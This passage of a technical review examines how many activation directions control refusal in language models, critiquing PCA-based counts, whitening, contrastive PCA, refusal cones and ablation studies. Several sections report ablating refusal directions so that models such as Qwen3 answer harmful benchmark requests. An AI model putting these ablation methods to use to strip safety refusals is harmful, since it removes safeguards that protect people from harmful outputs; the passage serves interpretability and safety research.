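Subtracting the matrix's own mean raised the template-matched count to 76–80. Much of that mean was a shift that chat training also caused on harmless prompts, but subtracting it also removes any average change specific to harmful prompts. Nakamura therefore subtracted the average shift on 200 harmless prompts instead. The cosine between the first component and the refusal direction rose from 0.18–0.39 to 0.50–0.86. The count was roughly 40–60, so the matrix that best recovered the refusal direction did not have the lowest count.

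Subtracting the mean does not reduce the variance of an outlier coordinate. Timkey and van Schijndel found that it helped little in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outlier coordinates have high variance as well as large means.

Dropping outlier coordinates leaves the other coordinates unchanged but discards any refusal signal in the dropped ones. It also makes small variation in the remaining coordinates a larger share of the total variance. Researchers do not always agree on which coordinates are outliers. *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models* found some in a multilingual version of BERT, where an earlier study had found none.

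Dividing each activation by its length keeps its direction and prevents a few long activations from dominating, but it discards any information in the length and amplifies noise in short activations. It succeeds in the worked example because the outlier makes up nearly the whole length, so division turns it into a value close to 1, which centring removes. If the outlier had a mean of zero, it might be 0 for one prompt and 200 for another. The two activations would then have lengths of about 65 and 210, so after division the same refusal signal would be about three times as large for the first prompt as for the second.

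Standardising gives every coordinate equal weight, including any that are mostly noise, but keeps the correlations between them. Timkey and van Schijndel found that it worked best of several corrections for making cosine similarities match human judgments of word similarity, but this result may not carry over from word meaning to refusal.

**Whitening** also removes correlations, by multiplying each activation by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is a covariance matrix. If Σ comes from the data being measured, every eigenvalue becomes 1, so the spectrum no longer distinguishes between directions. If Σ comes from ordinary text, each eigenvalue is the ratio of the refusal data's variance along a direction to that of ordinary text. This preserves differences between the two, but it most amplifies the directions in which ordinary text varies least, and those variances are poorly estimated. With 10,000 text samples,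 4,096 coordinates and a true variance of 1 everywhere, the sample eigenvalues would range from about 0.13 to 2.7. Whitening would then inflate the variance of new data by a factor of nearly 8 along the smallest axes.

Unequal variance can greatly affect a study's conclusions. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, whitening GPT-2's word vectors changed whether the result was statistically significant in 5 of 10 tests for biased associations. One effect size rose from −0.01 to 1.55.

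The activations alone don't determine which scaling is right. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) stretched the internal coordinates of image classifiers without changing the function each network computes, but cosines and nearest neighbours still changed. A dimension count would also change, so it needs a stated scaling and preferably a reason for choosing it.

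### Comparing layers with different activation lengths

Activations tend to grow longer from layer to layer, so a longer refusal direction in a late layer may reflect only that growth. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) correct for this growth by dividing the refusal direction at each layer, computed as a difference in means, by the average activation length there. A refusal direction of length 10 scores 0.2 if the average activation length is 50, and one of length 20 scores 0.1 if the average is 200.

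Researchers trained three base models to refuse harmful requests in three ways: imitating example answers, imitating answers that include written reasoning, and learning from preferred and rejected answers. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the scaled length peaked between layers 22 and 30 after training on plain examples or preferences. After training with reasoning, it rose gradually without a sharp peak. Gemma 2 9B differed mainly after preference training, when the scaled length was greatest in the late layers.

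Dividing a whole layer by one number doesn't change a dimension count within that layer, because the counts ignore overall size. It matters when directions from several layers are stacked, because the longest would otherwise dominate. A direction's scaled length, meaning its length divided by the average activation length, is also sensitive to outliers. If a constant value of 200 appeared in one coordinate of activations of length 50, the average length would rise to 206, and the scaled length of an unchanged refusal direction of length 10 would fall from 0.2 to 0.05. Dividing by the spread of activations along the refusal direction would avoid this.

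Nguyen and colleagues also added the refusal direction at different layers to see where it best restored refusals. In the reasoning-trained Gemma, adding it at the five layers with the greatest scaled length reduced successful jailbreaks by 18.8 percentage points, compared with 5.8 points at the five layers where swapping activations between prompts had the largest effect. Scaled length seems useful for predicting where steering works. But the layers in the second group come later, where activations are probably longer, so the same steering strength may have been a smaller relative change.

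### Refusal on a low-variance axis

Suppose topic varies along one axis with a variance of 100 for both harmful and harmless prompts. On a second axis, which represents refusal, harmful prompts average +1 and harmless ones −1, with a variance of 0.04 within each group. A threshold at 0 on the refusal axis separates the groups almost perfectly, because each average lies five standard deviations away from it. But the variance across both groups combined is only 1.04 on this axis, so PCA ranks it below the topic axis. The topic axis explains 99% of the variance, the participation ratio is 1.02, and keeping only enough components to explain 95% of the variance would discard the refusal axis.

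Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis*, address this problem by comparing a target dataset with a background dataset. Their method ranks directions by

(variance in the target) − α × (variance in the background)

where the researcher chooses α. In one test, they placed handwritten digits on photographs of grass. Ordinary PCA mostly found variation in the grass, while the contrastive version, with plain grass as the background, separated the zeros from the ones.

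The method centres each dataset separately, so it would remove the difference between the harmful and harmless means if harmful prompts were the target and harmless ones the background. Pooling both kinds of prompt in the target, with only harmless prompts as the background, keeps that difference. In the two-axis example, the topic axis then scores 100 − 100α and the refusal axis 1.04 − 0.04α, so refusal ranks first only if α is above 0.99.

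Small samples make this harder, because an estimate of a variance of 100 from 128 prompts is typically off by about 12.5, far more than the difference of 1 on the refusal axis. In *Identifying patterns differing between high-dimensional datasets with generalized contrastive PCA*, de Oliveira, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in simulated data. In one case an α of 2.6 gave the right answer but 2.2 and 3.0 did not, and a researcher with real data would have no way to tell which value was right.

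de Oliveira and colleagues therefore rank directions by relative change. One version divides the difference between the two variances by their sum. The refusal axis scores (1.04 − 0.04)/(1.04 + 0.04) = 0.93, and the topic axis scores 0, give or take about 0.09 with 128 prompts in each dataset. A drawback is that some directions have no measured variance in either dataset when there are fewer samples than coordinates, as in most refusal studies. The ratio is undefined there, and the software has to exclude those directions.

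According to Woller, Menrath and Gharabaghi (2025), in *Generalized contrastive PCA is equivalent to generalized eigendecomposition*, the relative method solves the same kind of equation as linear discriminant analysis, a much older technique for separating labelled groups. For two groups, discriminant analysis uses the direction

w = S⁻¹r

where r is the difference in means and S is the covariance within the groups. Suppose that the harmful prompts in the two-axis example also differ in topic, so that r = (5, 2). The cosine between r and the refusal axis is only 0.37. Discriminant analysis divides each coordinate by its variance within the groups, which gives (5/100, 2/0.04) = (0.05, 50), almost exactly along the refusal axis.

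Discriminant analysis can find a refusal signal that PCA misses, but it can't count refusal dimensions without labels beyond "refused" and "harmless", because it returns one direction for two groups and at most k − 1 for k groups. Eleven categories of refused prompts and one of harmless prompts would give at most eleven directions. The method also needs an invertible S, so with few prompts a researcher has to reduce the number of coordinates first or add a small constant to every variance.

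### How many coordinates the refusal direction uses

In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) asked how many coordinates of the refusal direction matter. In four open chat models, the largest 51% to 54% of coordinates accounted for 95% of the direction's squared length. Ablation restricted to those coordinates had 97% to 101% of the effect of ordinary ablation. They interpret this as evidence that refusal is sparse, meaning concentrated in a limited set of coordinates.

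The evidence for sparsity is weak, because the largest 55% or so of a random Gaussian vector's coordinates hold 95% of its squared length. Similarly, about 10% of the coordinates retained up to half of the steering effect, and the largest 10% of a Gaussian vector's coordinates hold 44% of its squared length. The refusal directions are at most slightly more concentrated than a random Gaussian vector, and each had between one and eight unusually large coordinates.

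Siu and colleagues ran two controls. The first used roughly the half of the refusal direction's coordinates with the smallest magnitudes and recovered at most 15% of the effect. Those coordinates contain only about 5% of the direction's squared length, so they should do little in any case. The second rotated the refusal direction at random, kept the same number of its largest coordinates, and recovered 0.6% to 11.2% of the effect. But it left the activations unrotated, so the rotated vector no longer pointed along refusal and would probably have failed even with all its coordinates. A better test would rotate the activations and the direction together, then keep the largest coordinates. If about half of the coordinates still recovered most of the effect, the model's own coordinates would not be special.

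Sparsity in coordinates is different from low rank. A matrix whose rows are all multiples of (1, 1, 1, 1) has rank one but uses every coordinate, while a matrix whose rows vary independently along 10 of 4,096 coordinates is very sparse but has rank 10. Rotating the axes changes how many coordinates a direction uses but doesn't change the rank. So if a refusal direction uses half the coordinates, that doesn't mean refusal has 2,000 dimensions, and a sparser direction would have the same rank.

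How widely refusal is spread across coordinates affects the treatments above. Standardising erased refusal in the worked example because refusal lay on a single coordinate. If the same extra variance of 100 were spread evenly over the 4,095 ordinary coordinates, refusal would keep an eigenvalue of about 99 after standardising, and the participation ratio would be 1,232 instead of 4,096. Dropping a few outlier coordinates should also remove little of a real refusal direction, unless its largest entries are on those coordinates.

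## Do the counts predict how many directions control refusal?

Spectral measures count the directions along which activations vary, while intervention studies count the directions that researchers have to change to switch refusal on and off. For refusals of harmful requests, one direction is often enough, but some models keep refusing after researchers remove it, and removing a few more then makes a large difference. Apart from Labunets's work on stable rank in one small model, nobody appears to have tested whether a spectral count predicts when removing one direction is not enough.

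### Variance without control, and control without variance

In the earlier example with 301 coordinates, the spectrum gave a count in the hundreds, although only one coordinate controlled refusal. A spectrum can also give too low a count. Suppose 96 of 100 harmful prompts raise one coordinate by 10, the other 4 raise a second coordinate by 10, and the model refuses when either coordinate exceeds 4. Harmless prompts leave both at 0. The uncentred eigenvalues are 96 and 4, so the participation ratio is 1.08 and the first component alone passes the 95% threshold. But the model still refuses four prompts after the first coordinate is ablated, and suppressing every refusal requires ablating two directions.

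Directions with little variance can also have strong effects in real models. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, trained vectors that change a model's behaviour when added to its activations. Only 1% to 2% of the vectors' squared length lay in the top tenth of the principal components, compared with about 10% for a random vector.

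However, a direction can have a large effect on the output without giving control over it. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) looked for directions of high curvature, along which small changes to a steering vector alter the model's behaviour most abruptly. In a test on sentiment, the 15 directions of highest curvature overlapped with the 15 of highest variance about as little as two random sets would. In all 36 conditions, steering along only the high-curvature directions shifted behaviour the wrong way for most inputs.

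The high-curvature directions held only 1% to 5% of the squared length of an ordinary steering vector but caused most of its disruption to generated text. A vector meant to strengthen refusal in Qwen2.5 7B instead lowered the refusal rate from 78% to 36–44%. With its high-curvature part removed, the same vector raised the rate to 88–98%. The original vector came from only 20 pairs of examples and had a cosine of at most 0.20 with the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues, so it may have been a poor estimate. Still, a count of the directions that strongly affect the model's output would have included many that are useless for controlling refusal.

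*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering worked better, and backfired on fewer inputs, when individual activation differences had a high average cosine with the steering vector computed from them. A high average cosine also keeps the uncentred stable rank low. If all the differences have length 1 and their average cosine with the steering vector is 0.8, the stable rank is at most 1/0.8², or about 1.6. A low stable rank may therefore indicate that one direction will work well, but researchers can't use a high one to work out how many directions they would need.

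### Steering dimensionality

Wang and colleagues define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of directions that reliably controls it. Adding the directions must induce the behaviour, and ablating them must suppress it. Control should improve as researchers include more directions up to that number, then level off. A response counts as a success only if the behaviour changed as intended and the text remains coherent.

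Testing addition alone could undercount the directions that control refusal. In the earlier case of 100 harmful prompts, adding either of the two directions makes the model refuse, but suppressing every refusal takes both, so the steering dimensionality is two.

Wang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B with subspaces of one, two, three and five directions. They extracted each subspace with k-means, PCA and SVD from 200 pairs of examples. To test addition, they used 50 harmless queries. To test ablation, they used 50 prompts of each of four kinds:

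- harmful requests
- harmful requests with an instruction to refuse harmful requests
- harmful requests with an instruction to refuse everything
- harmless requests with an instruction to refuse everything

Another language model judged whether each response was a refusal and whether it was coherent.

One direction extracted from harmful and harmless prompts was enough to control refusal in both models. Adding it induced refusal almost as well as adding more directions. Ablating it suppressed refusals of harmful requests, whether or not the models were instructed to refuse them. In Qwen, ablating three or five directions made the text less coherent, so the success rate fell.

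All three extraction methods worked in Qwen, but only k-means and SVD worked in Llama. PCA may have failed there because centring removes the refusal direction. In Qwen, the pairs may have varied enough along that direction for PCA to recover it anyway.

The result shows that one direction is sufficient to control refusal in these two models, but not that only one such direction exists. Once a single direction has stopped nearly all refusals, adding a second can reduce them only slightly further. Wang and colleagues note that the different methods found distinct directions that control refusal comparably well.

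Even five directions did not reliably control refusals in general contexts. These directions came from refusing and agreeing answers to the same harmless questions. In Llama, the results for k-means mostly levelled off after three directions, but ablation remained ineffective on all four kinds of prompt. In Qwen, ablation changed how often the model refused but also badly damaged coherence. The directions from harmful and harmless prompts did little to suppress these general refusals either. Wang and colleagues conclude that general refusal has a much richer geometry than safety refusal.

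Six or ten directions might fail just as five did. Control in Llama levelled off at a low level, which suggests that the extraction missed whatever drives these refusals. Wang and colleagues read the activations at the end of each answer, when the model had already refused or agreed. Their examples also appear to have left out the instruction to refuse, whereas the test prompts for general refusal included it, and a model can attend to an instruction again for every word it writes. The directions may therefore represent the text of a refusal rather than what makes the model follow an instruction to refuse.

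Other refusals unrelated to safety look closer to safety refusals when researchers read activations before the answer begins. Son and colleagues did this for questions whose answers a model cannot know and found a direction fairly similar to the one for unsafe requests. Reading general refusals at the same position would show how much of their distance from safety refusals comes from the extraction method.

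### Cones and independent directions

Wollschläger and colleagues found refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. A direction had to induce refusal when added, suppress it when ablated, and leave answers to harmless prompts largely unchanged. They then looked for cones in which every direction met these conditions, and tested 256 directions from each cone. The weakest directions became much less effective as the cones' dimension rose. Larger Qwen2.5 models supported cones of higher dimension, possibly because their activations have more coordinates (5,120 in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B model).

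A cone with several dimensions can exist even if refusal has a single control axis. Suppose the model refuses when an activation's component along that axis exceeds 8.5. Harmful prompts have a component of 10, harmless ones have 0, and activations do not vary in any other way. Five perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of 0.447 with the axis. Ablating any one of them removes a fifth of the harmful component, leaving 8, so the model stops refusing. Adding any one of them at a length of 20 gives harmless prompts a component of 8.9, so the model refuses them.

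Every other direction in the five-dimensional cone lies closer to the axis than the edges do and has a larger effect, so the whole cone works. Its dimension reflects how close harmful prompts are to the threshold. This would also explain why the weakest directions got worse in larger cones. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) reports a similar concentration in vectors optimised for 99 other concepts in a small Gemma model. On average, the first component explained 79% of their variance, and the next two 12% and 4%.

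Perpendicular directions are also not necessarily independent. Ablating one direction leaves the component along a perpendicular one unchanged at that point in the network. But later layers compute their output from the altered activation, and may write less along the second direction. Wollschläger and colleagues forced a refusal direction to be perpendicular to the difference in means, and found that ablating either one still weakened the other in later layers.

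They therefore introduced a stricter condition, representational independence, which requires that ablating one direction not change the cosine between the other direction and the activations in any layer examined. This condition covers indirect effects through later layers as well as the geometry within one layer.

The search found several directions that were nearly independent of the difference in means and of one another. Ablating each one suppressed refusal more than ablating random vectors did, although the later ones had weaker effects. In Gemma 2 2B, each direction added to a joint ablation suppressed more refusals, and ablating four or more together was more effective than ablating the difference in means. Combining differences in means from several layers gave no such improvement. Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms produce refusal.

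This is the best evidence for extra mechanisms, but the directions could still be covering one control axis that the difference in means only partly matches. If the difference in means had a cosine of 0.9 with that axis, a direction perpendicular to it could contain up to 19% of the axis's squared length. Sampling error alone would probably leave a smaller gap. Joad and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.96 between small-sample and large-sample directions, which corresponds to only 8%. Topic and phrasing could widen the gap, because they also contribute to the difference in means.

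There is some evidence that the difference in means contains material unrelated to refusal. Ablating it in Gemma 2 2B lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, from 55.8 to 47.8, while ablating a single optimised direction lowered it only to 51.4. Across seven models, the optimised directions reduced this loss by 40% on average. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that they optimised every direction towards the same target answers, which may have limited their ability to find distinct mechanisms.

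In Gemma 2 2B, they also tried several directions from the four-dimensional cone on each prompt and kept the most effective one. This suppressed more refusals than sampling the same number of answers with one direction and keeping the best, but the advantage disappeared as the number of attempts grew. Different directions therefore seem to work on somewhat different prompts. This could happen even if a single axis controlled refusal, because each direction also contains different components unrelated to refusal.

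Low cosines alone are weak evidence for separate mechanisms. In *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering*, Bunin, Bylinkin and colleagues (2026) found an effective intervention that moved activations away from the usual refusal direction, but they caution that two unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular by default. A control would need to keep the intervention close to the refusal direction and measure how much effect it loses. Outside refusal, *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) found that vectors for five traits had cosines of at most 0.086 but produced overlapping changes in how independently the model acted.

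### Eleven directions with one trade-off

The eleven category directions that Joad and colleagues found in Gemma 2 9B had much the same effect when added, and the pattern mostly held in two other models. With ten of the eleven directions, refusal of harmful test prompts rose from 50% to 88–100% in Llama 3 8B and to 93–97% in Qwen 7B. Refusal of harmless prompts rose almost equally. With the eleventh, the direction for incomplete requests, refusal of harmful prompts reached only 65% in Llama and stayed at 50% in Qwen.

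Joad and colleagues looked for an explanation with sparse autoencoders, networks that express an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. They found a small core of features that was active across the categories of refusal, and many others that were specific to one topic or style, such as legal disclaimers. Adding directions built from the refusal features produced a similar trade-off between refusals of harmful and harmless requests, while directions built from randomly chosen features had much weaker and less regular effects. A shared core would explain why the directions have similar effects on whether the model refuses, and the specific features would explain why the wording differs.

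The directions differed more under ablation. Joad and colleagues ablated each one on the same pool of harmful prompts that the models had refused. They also tested a single direction estimated from a mixture of all eleven categories. The table shows the share of refusals that each ablation removed.

| Model | Median of the eleven category directions | Best category direction | Mixed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
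| Qwen 7B | 6.5% | 73.5% | 87.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.5% | 39.1% | 69.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.3% | 14.1% | 81.1% |

The mixed direction is still a single direction, so its success shows how much the result of ablation depends on the prompts used to estimate the direction. The same pattern appears in the earlier invented example with eleven categories, where ablating one category's direction leaves the model refusing prompts from the others. Averaging over all eleven categories shrinks each topic's contribution to an eleventh. Ablating this average direction lowers the coordinate that decides refusal from 1 to −0.08 for the average prompt in every category, and the model stops refusing.

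In this case, a count based on category directions would overstate the number needed to control refusal. The stack of eleven directions needs ten components to reach 95%, but one well-chosen direction is enough for control.

Real refusals do not fit the invented case perfectly, since 13% to 31% of them survived ablation of the mixed direction. Ablating the general safety direction also removed only 2% to 14% of refusals in the common pool, which is hard to reconcile with the group's report that it eliminated most safety-related refusals. The mix of prompts in the pool may explain some of the difference.

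### Gains from additional directions

*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) reports that one direction is not enough in larger models. Its method trains a nonlinear classifier to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts by their activations, then finds the directions along which the classifier's output changes fastest. The eigenvalues therefore measure the classifier's sensitivity rather than the variance of the activations.

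The next table shows the share of harmful benchmark requests to which each model gave a harmful answer, before and after ablating one, three or five of these directions.

| Model | Unmodified | One direction | Three directions | Five directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% | 77% | 75% | 96% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
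| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

Winninger takes the results as a sign that larger models represent refusal in more dimensions. But the 14B model still refused most requests with five directions ablated, so its result gives no estimate of how many would be enough. In two of the smaller models, ablating three directions worked no better than ablating one. The two language models that graded the answers agreed only 84% of the time, so small differences in the table mean little.

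The number of directions needed also depends on how researchers find them. In Qwen3 8B, ablating five directions gave a rate of 73% with Winninger's method, 37% with directions computed for separate topics, and 34% with directions from an optimised cone. The best single direction from any method gave only 23%. This model provides the strongest evidence against the view that a single direction controls refusal, unless every method estimated that direction poorly.

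Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *SOM Directions are Better than One* that, in all eight models they tested, ablating several closely aligned directions suppressed more refusals than ablating one. They selected the combinations of directions for their effectiveness, which gave the combinations an advantage over the single difference-in-means direction.

Winninger ablated random directions to check whether the loss of refusal came from general disruption. In Qwen3 1.7B, this raised the rate of harmful answers from 22% to 45%, so general disruption could explain part of the effect there. In the 8B and 14B models, ablating up to ten random directions did not change the refusal rate.

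That control is weaker than it seems, because an activation usually has only a small component along a random direction. If an activation has 4,096 coordinates and a length of 100, that component is typically about 1.6. The component along a direction chosen to separate harmful from harmless prompts is probably much larger, so ablating that direction changes the activation more. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, size-matched random changes lowered the refusal rate in Gemma 3 4B.

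Ablating several directions did not lower Qwen3 8B's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, so broad damage is unlikely to explain that model's results. The 14B model's score did fall, and Winninger could not explain why.

The added directions were much less effective at inducing refusal. In Qwen3 8B, adding the first direction made the model refuse harmless requests. The second did so for some requests but soon turned the output into nonsense. The third and fourth had almost no effect, and the fifth never induced a refusal. Ablating the later directions without the first was also much less effective than ablating all five. Winninger does not know whether this asymmetry reflects the geometry of refusal or an implementation mistake, and notes that the eigenvalues were not clearly related to how well the directions worked.

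The later directions fail half of Wang and colleagues' test. They also do not behave like separate mechanisms that can each trigger refusal, because adding any one such mechanism should be enough to trigger it.

*Angular Steering* (2025), which controls refusal by rotating activations within a plane, tested the value of a second direction by replacing it with a random one. Control worsened in most models but remained strong in Qwen2.5 7B, so the refusal direction accounted for most of the control in that model.

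### Extra mechanisms or better coverage

Ablating extra directions could reduce refusal further because the model has several mechanisms for refusal, each with its own direction. Alternatively, the first direction may be a poor estimate of a single control axis. If its cosine with that axis is 0.8 and the activations vary only along the axis, ablating it removes 64% of the component that controls refusal, and further directions can remove the other 36%. Each further direction also removes unrelated information, which may disrupt the model enough to make it refuse less.

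Better coverage seems the more likely explanation for much of the gain. A single direction from mixed prompts removed far more refusals than most category directions, and optimisation found single directions with fewer side effects than the difference-in-means direction. Winninger's later directions failed to induce refusal, which also fits this explanation. A direction with a small component along the control axis would need a very large push to induce refusal, and the text could become incoherent first. Additional mechanisms remain possible, given the results for independent directions in Gemma 2 2B and the results for Qwen3 8B. General disruption probably contributes to the gain in the smallest models.

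To tell these explanations apart, researchers would first need to estimate the best single direction they can from a wide range of prompts. They could then test on new prompts whether directions perpendicular to it still help. A real second mechanism should pass both halves of the steering test: adding its direction should produce coherent refusals, and ablating it should have a larger effect than random changes of the same size.

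The comparison should hold damage to other abilities constant, because five directions may suppress more refusals simply by changing the model more. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) applies a suitable design to steering in general. It chooses the strength of each intervention on validation data, within limits on lost capability, and fixes it before the final test. It separately measures how similar two directions are and how much steering one behaviour changes another.

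Even finding a second direction that controls refusal would not establish how the model computes refusal. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that steering shows a way to control a behaviour, but that claiming the model uses a corresponding internal variable requires further evidence, such as consistent effects on new kinds of data.

Researchers might also look for directions that each control only one kind of refusal, such as refusals about fraud or refusals about weapons. Finding them would not be enough to show a second mechanism, because the invented case with eleven categories produces the same pattern from one control axis. Researchers would also have to remove the shared direction from each category direction and ablate what remains. In the invented case, the remainder contains only topic coordinates, so ablating it has no effect on refusal. If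 ablating the remainder for fraud in a real model suppressed refusals about fraud, and size-matched random changes did not, that would be good evidence of a second mechanism.
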